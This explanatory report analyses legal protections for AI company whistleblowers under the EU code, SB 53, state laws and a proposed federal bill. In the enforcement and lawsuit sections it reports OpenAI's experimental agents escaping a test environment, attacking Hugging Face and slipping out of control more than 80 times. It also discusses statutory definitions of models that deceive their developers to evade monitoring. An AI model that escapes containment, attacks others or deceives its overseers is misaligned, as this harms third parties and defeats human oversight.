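The European Union has asked for similar promises in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the passages on staff, and Meta refused to sign.

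Companies that sign this chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code gives examples of what this can look like:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know which channels to use.
- Staff actually use the channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance by publishing it.
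- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

The example about retaliation is broader in one way than the EU's Whistleblower Directive, because it covers information about a serious risk even if nobody has broken a rule. But these are only examples, and a company could argue that it has a healthy risk culture without following all of them. A draft from March 2025 included a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who went to the authorities, which the final version reduced to an item on the list of examples.

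Only the European Commission's AI Office can enforce the code against a company. An employee whose employer ignores the code can report this to the office, but cannot sue for the breach.

### Could an employee sue over a broken promise?

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic's post announcing the rewrite, calls the policy a "voluntary framework". California's SB 53 already required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework, but that duty does not make the framework a contract with staff.

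An employee who lost her job for reporting a breach would therefore have to argue that the promise of protection had become part of her contract. The *Turner* decision, which kept internal policies out of wrongful-discharge claims, does not rule this out, because breach of contract is a separate claim. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer's written personnel policies can become implied terms of a contract. A specific promise to people who use a specific procedure is more likely to qualify than a general statement about caring for safety. But the court also noted that most judges do not let an implied term override an at-will agreement that the employee has signed. AI companies usually ask employees to sign one. Anthropic could also argue that it wrote its framework for the public rather than for its employees.

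Even if the promise became a contract term, the company could probably withdraw it. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, once promised its managers continued employment as long as its business conditions did not change materially. It ended the policy in 1992 without showing that those conditions had changed. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer may end an indefinite policy without its staff's agreement if the policy has been in force for a reasonable time, the employer gives reasonable notice, and staff keep the benefits they have already earned. Under this rule, Anthropic could stop protecting staff who report breaches in the future, but it would have more trouble withdrawing protection from someone who had already relied on the promise and filed a report.

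Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help it keep to its mission. Staff have no vote, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

Some changes have relaxed a requirement that the company had missed or would soon have to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, reasonably, that a longer interval would prevent rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025, eight days before it applied its next level of security to a new model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand. An employee about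 to report that the company was not ready for such insiders would no longer have been reporting a breach.

The compensation would also be limited. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who sues over a broken employment contract can recover her financial loss, but not damages for distress or an extra sum to punish the employer. Suppose that an engineer earns $400,000 a year and finds an equally well-paid job six months after her dismissal. She has lost

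$400,000 × ½ = $200,000

in salary. She may have lost far more in unvested equity, but the company would reply that she might have left before it vested and that her new employer has given her equity too.

If the company ignored an employee's report but let her keep her job, she would recover nothing, because she would have lost no money. A court would also be very unlikely to order Anthropic to investigate a report or withdraw a model at an employee's request. This makes the promise to act on reports, which matters most for safety, the hardest for her to enforce.

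### Whether staff must follow the framework or report breaches

The published frameworks bind companies and contain very little about what individual employees must do. Anthropic promises to maintain a process that staff can use, but no version of the procedure requires anyone to use it. An engineer who knows about a hidden test result and doesn't report it breaks no duty in the framework.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the main exception. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included promptly telling the board about any breach that posed a material risk. In version 3.0, Anthropic assigned this duty to the company, although the officer must still receive and deal with reports.

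Employment terms may indirectly bind other employees to the framework, because they usually require staff to follow company policies. A company could discipline an engineer for skipping a test that the framework requires, just as Conjecture could dismiss someone for leaking a secret. But no major developer seems to have published a contract or staff policy that expressly binds individual employees to its framework.

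A duty to report breaches would make reporting easier for staff. An engineer could tell her colleagues that she had no choice, and her manager would find it harder to call her disloyal. But the company could also use the duty against junior staff, for instance by dismissing an engineer who failed to report a decision made by her own managers. The duty would work best if the company also protected people whose reports turned out to be mistaken.

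### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's promise about public criticism when he left the company. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI systems that could improve themselves.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that its equity starts to vest after six, so he left with none. He would have lost the same amount if he had resigned without saying anything. If he had stayed two more months, he could have kept some equity, and under Anthropic's promise he should have been just as free to speak.

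Coxon saw an advantage in leaving Anthropic with nothing, since he no longer gained from a rise in its valuation. A former employee who holds shares in an AI company has a financial incentive to keep quiet even if no contract requires it. Coxon still had this incentive with OpenAI, where he had kept his equity, but he criticised the company anyway. Neither company is reported to have taken action against him.

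Most of what he wrote was opinion, but he also described conversations inside the company. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time" and that he was quoting them literally. Internal discussions are confidential information in Saunders' sense, though not trade secrets, and a broadly worded confidentiality agreement might have covered them.

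Objecting would have been awkward for Anthropic, because one of its senior researchers publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Staff at Anthropic can evidently say alarming things about AI in general. The company would find it much harder to keep its promises if a junior employee revealed that it had hidden a particular test result.

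The internal reporting procedure would not have helped Coxon. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he had no obvious breach to report. He objected to the race itself, which the framework allows Anthropic to take part in, and he took that objection to the public and then to lawmakers. In early October, CNA's *Former Anthropic researcher Coxon to testify at New York City AI hearing* relayed a Bloomberg report that he would appear before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safety bills.

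## California's SB 53 and the contracts it forbids

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers in California to follow their own safety frameworks, which were usually only voluntary commitments before 2026. It also forbids rules and contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

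### A duty to follow the framework

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework and follow it.

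The framework has to explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights. It must also cover risks from models that the developer uses internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

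- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its framework, publish a required document, or report a serious incident, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Bullock and Arnold had found it highly uncertain whether a company that lied about a dangerous cyber test would be breaking any law. SB 53 removes much of that uncertainty if the danger is large enough.

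Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so a single violation would cost it little. Frontier developers with lower revenue must still report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers.

The Act also leaves each developer to write its own standards. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Vague wording in a framework makes a breach harder to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those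 safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

A company may have more than one set of safety promises. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. An employee who reports a breach of the voluntary policy may therefore be told that the company has broken no law.

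Staff have much stronger protection when the legal framework contains the promise. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the testing organisation METR, point out that all California-based employees may now report a breach of the framework under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking. An engineer dismissed for reporting such a breach can name a statute, which the employee in *Turner* could not do.

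### Covered employees

The Act's own whistleblower rules protect a smaller group. A "covered employee" is one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are events of four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
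- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A researcher who tests whether a model can help make weapons is clearly covered. A security engineer who guards the weights should be as well. Someone who designs a chatbot's menus is not, even if she sees the researcher's alarming test results on a shared drive. An engineer who trains models and notices one of them deceiving its monitors is a harder case, since looking for deception may not be part of her job. Courts must interpret the Act liberally, which would help her, but she would be relying on a judge to decide whether she was covered after her employer had already punished her.

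Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing every year. A company that chooses annual notices has to decide who receives them. An employee who doesn't receive one may conclude that the law does not protect her, even though coverage depends on her duties.

An earlier draft of SB 53, which LawAI described before the bill passed, protected contractors as well as employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. But other changes helped staff. The draft required a threat to more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered this threshold to 50. The draft also protected reports of false or misleading statements about how the company manages risk, whereas the final text protects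 reports of any violation of the Act.

### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the Act, or shows that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require anyone to have broken a law. The engineer in the first section's example, who found that a model could help make a biological weapon, could not use section 1102.5 because the release was legal. Under SB 53 she could report the danger to a state official, provided she reasonably believed that the model gave expert-level help and that a single attack could hurt more than 50 people.

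California's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk, so she would not have to show that the attack was likely. A 5% chance could easily meet that standard, although she would still have to persuade a court that the danger was specific and substantial. In Britain, a worker who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may struggle to describe it as a "likely" danger.

The list of causes omits some grave dangers. In LawAI's example, a company's test shows that its model provides extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, and the company hides the result and lies about it in public. LawAI concluded that the draft would probably not protect an employee who reported this. The enacted text has much the same gap, because its list of weapons does not include conventional explosives. The employee would have a better case if the company's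 framework promised to test for explosives, since lying about complying with the framework violates the Act.

SB 53 does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An employee in California who shared Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori's objections to Pentagon contracts would therefore get little protection from the Act, unless she could show that her company had broken its framework or made false statements about it.

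### Recipients and forbidden contracts

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. LawAI had recommended a government office or hotline dedicated to AI risks, so that reports would reach people equipped to handle sensitive technical information. A general hotline is less suited to this, but the Attorney General may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

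A developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents these reports. This applies to confidentiality agreements that staff signed before 2026, because enforcing one against a protected report would be a violation. Another provision forbids a developer to *enter into* a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. That section bans policies that prevent such reports but doesn't mention contracts, so SB 53 extends the ban to new contracts, though only for covered employees.

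SB 53 does not forbid non-disparagement clauses in general. A lifetime ban on criticising the company, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, would violate the law only to the extent that it prevented a covered employee from making a protected report. The company could still sue her for writing a critical article.

The law also protects staff least when they are leaving, which is when OpenAI applied the most pressure. It protects "an employee", and its definition does not mention former employees. If a company presents an exit agreement on a researcher's last day, she can argue that she was still covered when she signed. If it sends the agreement a week later, the company can argue that she was not. In November 2026 a panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an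 AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can propose bills to make these changes when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

Trade secrets complicate reports of dangers that break no law. Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53's whistleblower rules have no exception for trade secrets. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to an official applies only to suspected violations of law. If a researcher sends the Attorney General secret technical details about such a danger, her employer might bring a federal trade-secret claim. She could answer that the lawsuit was retaliation, but federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. She would be safer describing the danger in her first report and leaving out the method.

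### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information shows a serious danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee whose suspicion is unreasonable may therefore have no protection under SB 53 if the company identifies her.

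Every month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and on what it has done in response. This improves on Anthropic's safety framework, which gives staff no right to hear the outcome of a report. An anonymous reporter can get the updates by logging in to an outside reporting tool with a case number. Monthly updates also make it harder for a company to forget a report, since it would have to keep telling the reporter that nothing had happened.

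The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This duty does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing, but the Act does not expressly forbid the company to tell that person anyway. A careful employer would not show the chief executive a report about them, but an employee cannot rely on the statute alone to ensure this.

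### Remedies

An employee whose company violates these rules can sue, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the report. The whistleblower provisions set no fixed fine, but she can also seek other remedies under state law, including the penalty of up to $10,000 for violating section 1102.5.

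She can also ask for an injunction before trial. The judge should grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct will deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An early injunction could matter more to her than compensation, because a researcher who loses access to the company for two years may be of little help to anyone investigating its models.

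A forbidden contract is itself a violation, so the Act seems to let a covered employee challenge it before reporting anything. Former OpenAI staff who doubted that their non-disparagement clause was valid could challenge it only by breaking it.

### One suppressed result and three people who know about it

Suppose a large California developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill hundreds of people. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The company releases the model anyway and publishes a report saying its tests found no such ability. The safety researcher who ran the test, a product engineer who has seen the result, and an independent contractor who helped prepare the test all know the report is false.

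The table lists the law that each of them would rely on. Only SB 53 and section 1102.5 forbid the company to retaliate.

| Who reports | To a manager | To the Attorney General | To a third-party evaluator | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | SB 53 | SB 53 | Contract and public policy | Contract and public policy |
| Product engineer | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Contract and public policy | Contract and public policy |
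| Independent contractor | Contract | Federal trade-secret immunity | Contract and public policy | Contract and public policy |

The researcher is in the strongest position. She can report both the danger and the false statement to her manager or the Attorney General, and the company may not use her confidentiality agreement to stop her.

The product engineer can go to the same two recipients, because she reasonably believes that the company has violated a statute. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered, but its ban on restrictive contracts does not extend to her, and section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets. She would therefore be safer leaving the laboratory protocol out of her report that the company hid the result. She would also lose her protection if the company published the result honestly and released the model in line with its framework,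 because there would then be a danger but no violation. Only the researcher could safely report that danger.

The contractor has the least protection. If he tells a manager, the company can end his contract. If he tells the Attorney General in confidence, federal law protects him from a trade-secret suit but not from losing his job. If a staffing agency employs him, he may have rights against the agency under section 1102.5. SB 53 also directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, but a hidden test result alone does not qualify as one.

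A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices, would probably understand the result better than anyone else in the table, and might even have endorsed the model on incomplete information. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not protect an employee who tells one of them that the company has withheld something. The company could solve this by giving staff written permission to speak freely to its evaluators. Among government evaluators, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, should count as a federal authority, but the UK's AI Security Institute would not. The researcher could therefore go directly to the US body.

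Even a private evaluator who received the result might hesitate to use it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who examines them.

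If any of the three people went to a journalist, their protection would depend on the terms of their contract and on whether a judge was willing to set those terms aside. The court in *Erhart* was less willing to do so for disclosures to the press than for disclosures to the government. A journalist might get the false report corrected fastest, but could also publish details that would help someone misuse the model.

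### Enforcement so far

No enforcement case under SB 53 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI did not lead to a known lawsuit. The Attorney General may be investigating privately, or may have decided that other laws are better tools. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the Act passed, treats the Act's implementation as unfinished work whose results will matter well beyond California.

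From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an annual report on disclosures by covered employees, with identifying details removed. A low number of disclosures could mean that little is wrong, that the internal channels work, or that few employees know they are covered.

The law's first major test exposed a gap in the incidents it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Only the category of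 deceptive models might have applied, and OpenAI could have disputed that the agents deceived it in the way the law requires.

If a covered employee had seen agents leaving the test environment before the attack and reasonably believed that they might cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, the law would still have protected her for reporting the danger to the Attorney General. The whistleblower rules therefore apply earlier than the duty to report incidents, which begins only once something has gone wrong.

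In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed. Newsom's panel later recommended that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two statutes, but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

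Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The conduct in the last allegation resembles a breach of a safety framework, for which SB 53 has its own penalty. It may also support a claim under section 17200, which allows the state to treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

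The remedies may explain the choice of statutes. SB 53 offers the Attorney General a penalty but no power to have a developer's testing changed. In this case the state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would take 400 such violations to equal the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53:

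400 × $2,500 = $1,000,000

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements or affected customers separately. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the fines.

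The complaint's introduction uses staff opinion only as background. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control, which is a forecast about AI and not an account of what happened in the test environment. The introduction draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures for the facts of the attack and the wider pattern. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but the introduction does not accuse OpenAI of silencing or punishing anyone who objected. The coverage by the Associated Press, CBS News and the Los Angeles Times does not mention such an accusation either.

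Staff may become more important to the case. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and has answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. SB 53 protects covered employees who respond with evidence of a serious danger or a breach of that law. Section 1102.5 protects other current employees if they reasonably believe their information shows a violation of any law, including the ones Bonta has pleaded. Protection is less certain for contractors and former staff, some of whom may know a great deal about how the tests were run.

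OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that Bonta's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI company has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

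### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The act does not appear to contain its own whistleblower rules.

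New York staff may not need them as much, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers employees in any job, former employees and individual contractors, though they usually have to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The product engineer and the contractor in the example above would be better protected in New York than in California.

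Illinois's general whistleblower law already gives employees similar protection, but it is less clear whether the state's new frontier law adds anything for AI staff. Connecticut's broad AI law of May 2026 includes whistleblower protections specifically for staff who work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

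## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 1792. The bill would stop employers in the United States from punishing people who report serious dangers from AI, even when nobody has broken a law. Congress has not passed it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements deter current and former staff from going to the federal government.

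Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill, S. 1792, in a series of such laws that began with nuclear energy in 1978 and later covered airlines. The bill takes much of its procedure from the airline law.

### Who could report, and what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work, whatever its revenue or the size of its models. An engineer at a small start-up would therefore have the same rights as one at OpenAI. Unlike under SB 53's whistleblower rules, she would be covered whether or not safety is part of her job.

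The bill would not protect unpaid advisers. LawAI wanted whistleblower laws to cover them, along with the outside testers who are likely to notice new risks. A tester whom the developer pays directly would count as a contractor. But if she works for a separate testing organisation, the bill would apparently protect her only from retaliation by that organisation, because the developer does not pay her.

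She could report any of the following, as long as she reasonably believed that it had occurred:

- a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art;
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

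The last ground would help the engineer in the first section's example, whose company lawfully released a model that could help make a biological weapon. But it covers a failure to respond to a danger, so it might not protect early warnings. If she told her manager about the test result an hour after running the test, the company would not yet have had time to respond, and it could argue that the bill did not protect this first conversation. A judge might find that absurd, but Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

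The bill's provision on reporting lawbreaking covers only violations of federal law. A breach of California's SB 53 would not qualify by itself, so someone who reported one would still rely on state law.

She could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not count as a regulatory agency, because it tests models and does not primarily regulate companies.

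### From a complaint to a jury

If a company dismissed a researcher two weeks after she told a senator's office that it was ignoring a dangerous test result, she would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would notify the company and everyone else she named. The airline law gives people 90 days to file this complaint, and the bill sets no different deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period, but that applies to the later court case. A researcher who relied on the six-year period and waited a year to complain could lose her claim.

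The department would then investigate. Under the airline law's rules, the employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, they can order the company to take her back, and the order applies even while the company contests it at a hearing.

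The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for a warning. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, she would first have to show that her concerns fell within one of the three grounds and contributed to the decision to fire her. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired her over the alleged discrimination alone.

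If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and the researcher had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. A successful claim would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs. The engineer in an earlier example could recover $200,000 in lost salary for breach of contract. Under the bill, she would receive

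2 × $200,000 = $400,000

plus interest and legal costs. The bill does not mention equity. She could claim lost shares as part of her compensation, but the parties would probably argue about their value.

### Why arbitration matters

In arbitration, the two sides take their dispute to a private decision-maker, often a lawyer or retired judge, and give up their right to a trial. Many American employers require staff to agree to arbitration when they join, and OpenAI's exit release required it too. Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, and it keeps trade secrets out of a public courtroom.

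Arbitration also keeps the result from other employees. Suppose 500 people have signed the same non-disparagement clause, and one of them persuades an arbitrator that it is void. The decision binds only her and the company, and the other 499 may never hear of it. If a court had published the same ruling, any lawyer could have shown it to all of them. The company also learns which arguments work because it takes part in every arbitration, while each employee has to start without that knowledge.

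State legislatures can do little to stop employers from requiring arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that restrict arbitration agreements. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that penalised employers for making arbitration a condition of employment. An engineer who sues under SB 53 may therefore be bound by an earlier agreement to arbitrate. Congress can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act, and in 2010 it made one for staff of listed companies who report fraud.

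S. 1792 would do the same for AI. No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the rights and remedies in the bill, and the ban expressly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation before someone seeks relief. The wording is close to what LawAI recommended. But the ban would apply only to claims under the bill. If a company took a former employee to arbitration for criticising it in a newspaper, she could not use this provision to move the case to court.

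Bullock and Arnold believe that the waiver clause clearly settles the problem of confidentiality agreements, though the bill's protection is a little indirect. The clause voids a waiver of the right not to suffer retaliation, whereas a confidentiality agreement is a promise not to disclose. But the bill also forbids an employer to threaten or discriminate against someone in the terms of her employment or "post-employment" for a protected report. That ban would very probably cover suing a former employee for breach of contract because she went to a regulator.

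### How much danger an employee must show

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has a long history in whistleblower law. It appears in Illinois's general whistleblower statute, which covers dangers to employees, public health and safety. S. 1792 adds national security and omits dangers that affect only employees. It also requires a reasonable belief, while Illinois requires only good faith.

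SB 53 instead sets a numerical threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The table compares how the two approaches apply to a company that ignores a danger it knows about but has broken no law or framework.

| Danger | SB 53's catastrophic-risk test | The bill's "substantial and specific" test |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that could kill hundreds | Met | Met |
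| A model can carry out cyberattacks that would each cause $50 million in damage | Not met | Probably met |
| A model gives detailed help with a bombing that could kill 20 people | Not met | Probably met |
| Some future model might escape human control | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The cyberattack resembles Bullock and Arnold's example, which causes tens of millions of dollars in damage. Damage of $50 million would be a twentieth of California's threshold.

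Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may report a substantial and specific danger. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, has set other limits, however, in the case of Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had told the Washington Post that she had too few officers. The court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and it excluded harm that would occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions". Bullock and Arnold likewise think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

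That could be a problem for warnings about advanced AI, because the worst outcomes are often improbable in any single case. An engineer who sees a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people could stress the size of the harm, and the bill's phrase "may pose" would help her case a little. But her employer would stress the 95% chance that the model won't, and she could not be sure which argument a judge would prefer.

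A numerical threshold is less certain than it looks, because the employee has to estimate the casualties of an attack that hasn't happened. If she expects about 50 victims, she cannot know whether the law protects her. The argument for a high threshold is that it keeps ordinary disagreements about products away from the authorities and exposes fewer company secrets. LawAI prefers the Illinois approach and thinks California's legislators drafted their threshold mainly to avoid controversy.

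### Rivals, secrets and dangerous details

LawAI also takes seriously the concern that a whistleblower law could protect too many disclosures. If the law covered every disclosure about advanced models, dangerous details could spread, and a company could obtain a competitor's weights or algorithms by hiring one person who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

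The bill deals with this mainly by limiting who can receive a protected disclosure. It doesn't protect an engineer who hands secrets to a rival or posts them online, and her employer could dismiss and sue her as it can now. Nor does it protect someone who goes to a journalist or a watchdog group, even if the authorities have ignored her and she leaves out every technical detail. The Right to Warn signatories had asked companies to tolerate public disclosure once other channels had failed. British and EU law both protect public disclosure under certain conditions, and Congress could copy either model if it wanted to go that far.

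The bill is less clear about reports to officials that contain trade secrets. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, and the bill calls ignoring a danger an "AI violation" but would not make it illegal. As under SB 53, an engineer who sent an official the secret details of a lawful but dangerous model might face a trade-secret claim. Her employer could also argue that the bill did not protect her report at all, because it protects only a "lawful act". Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

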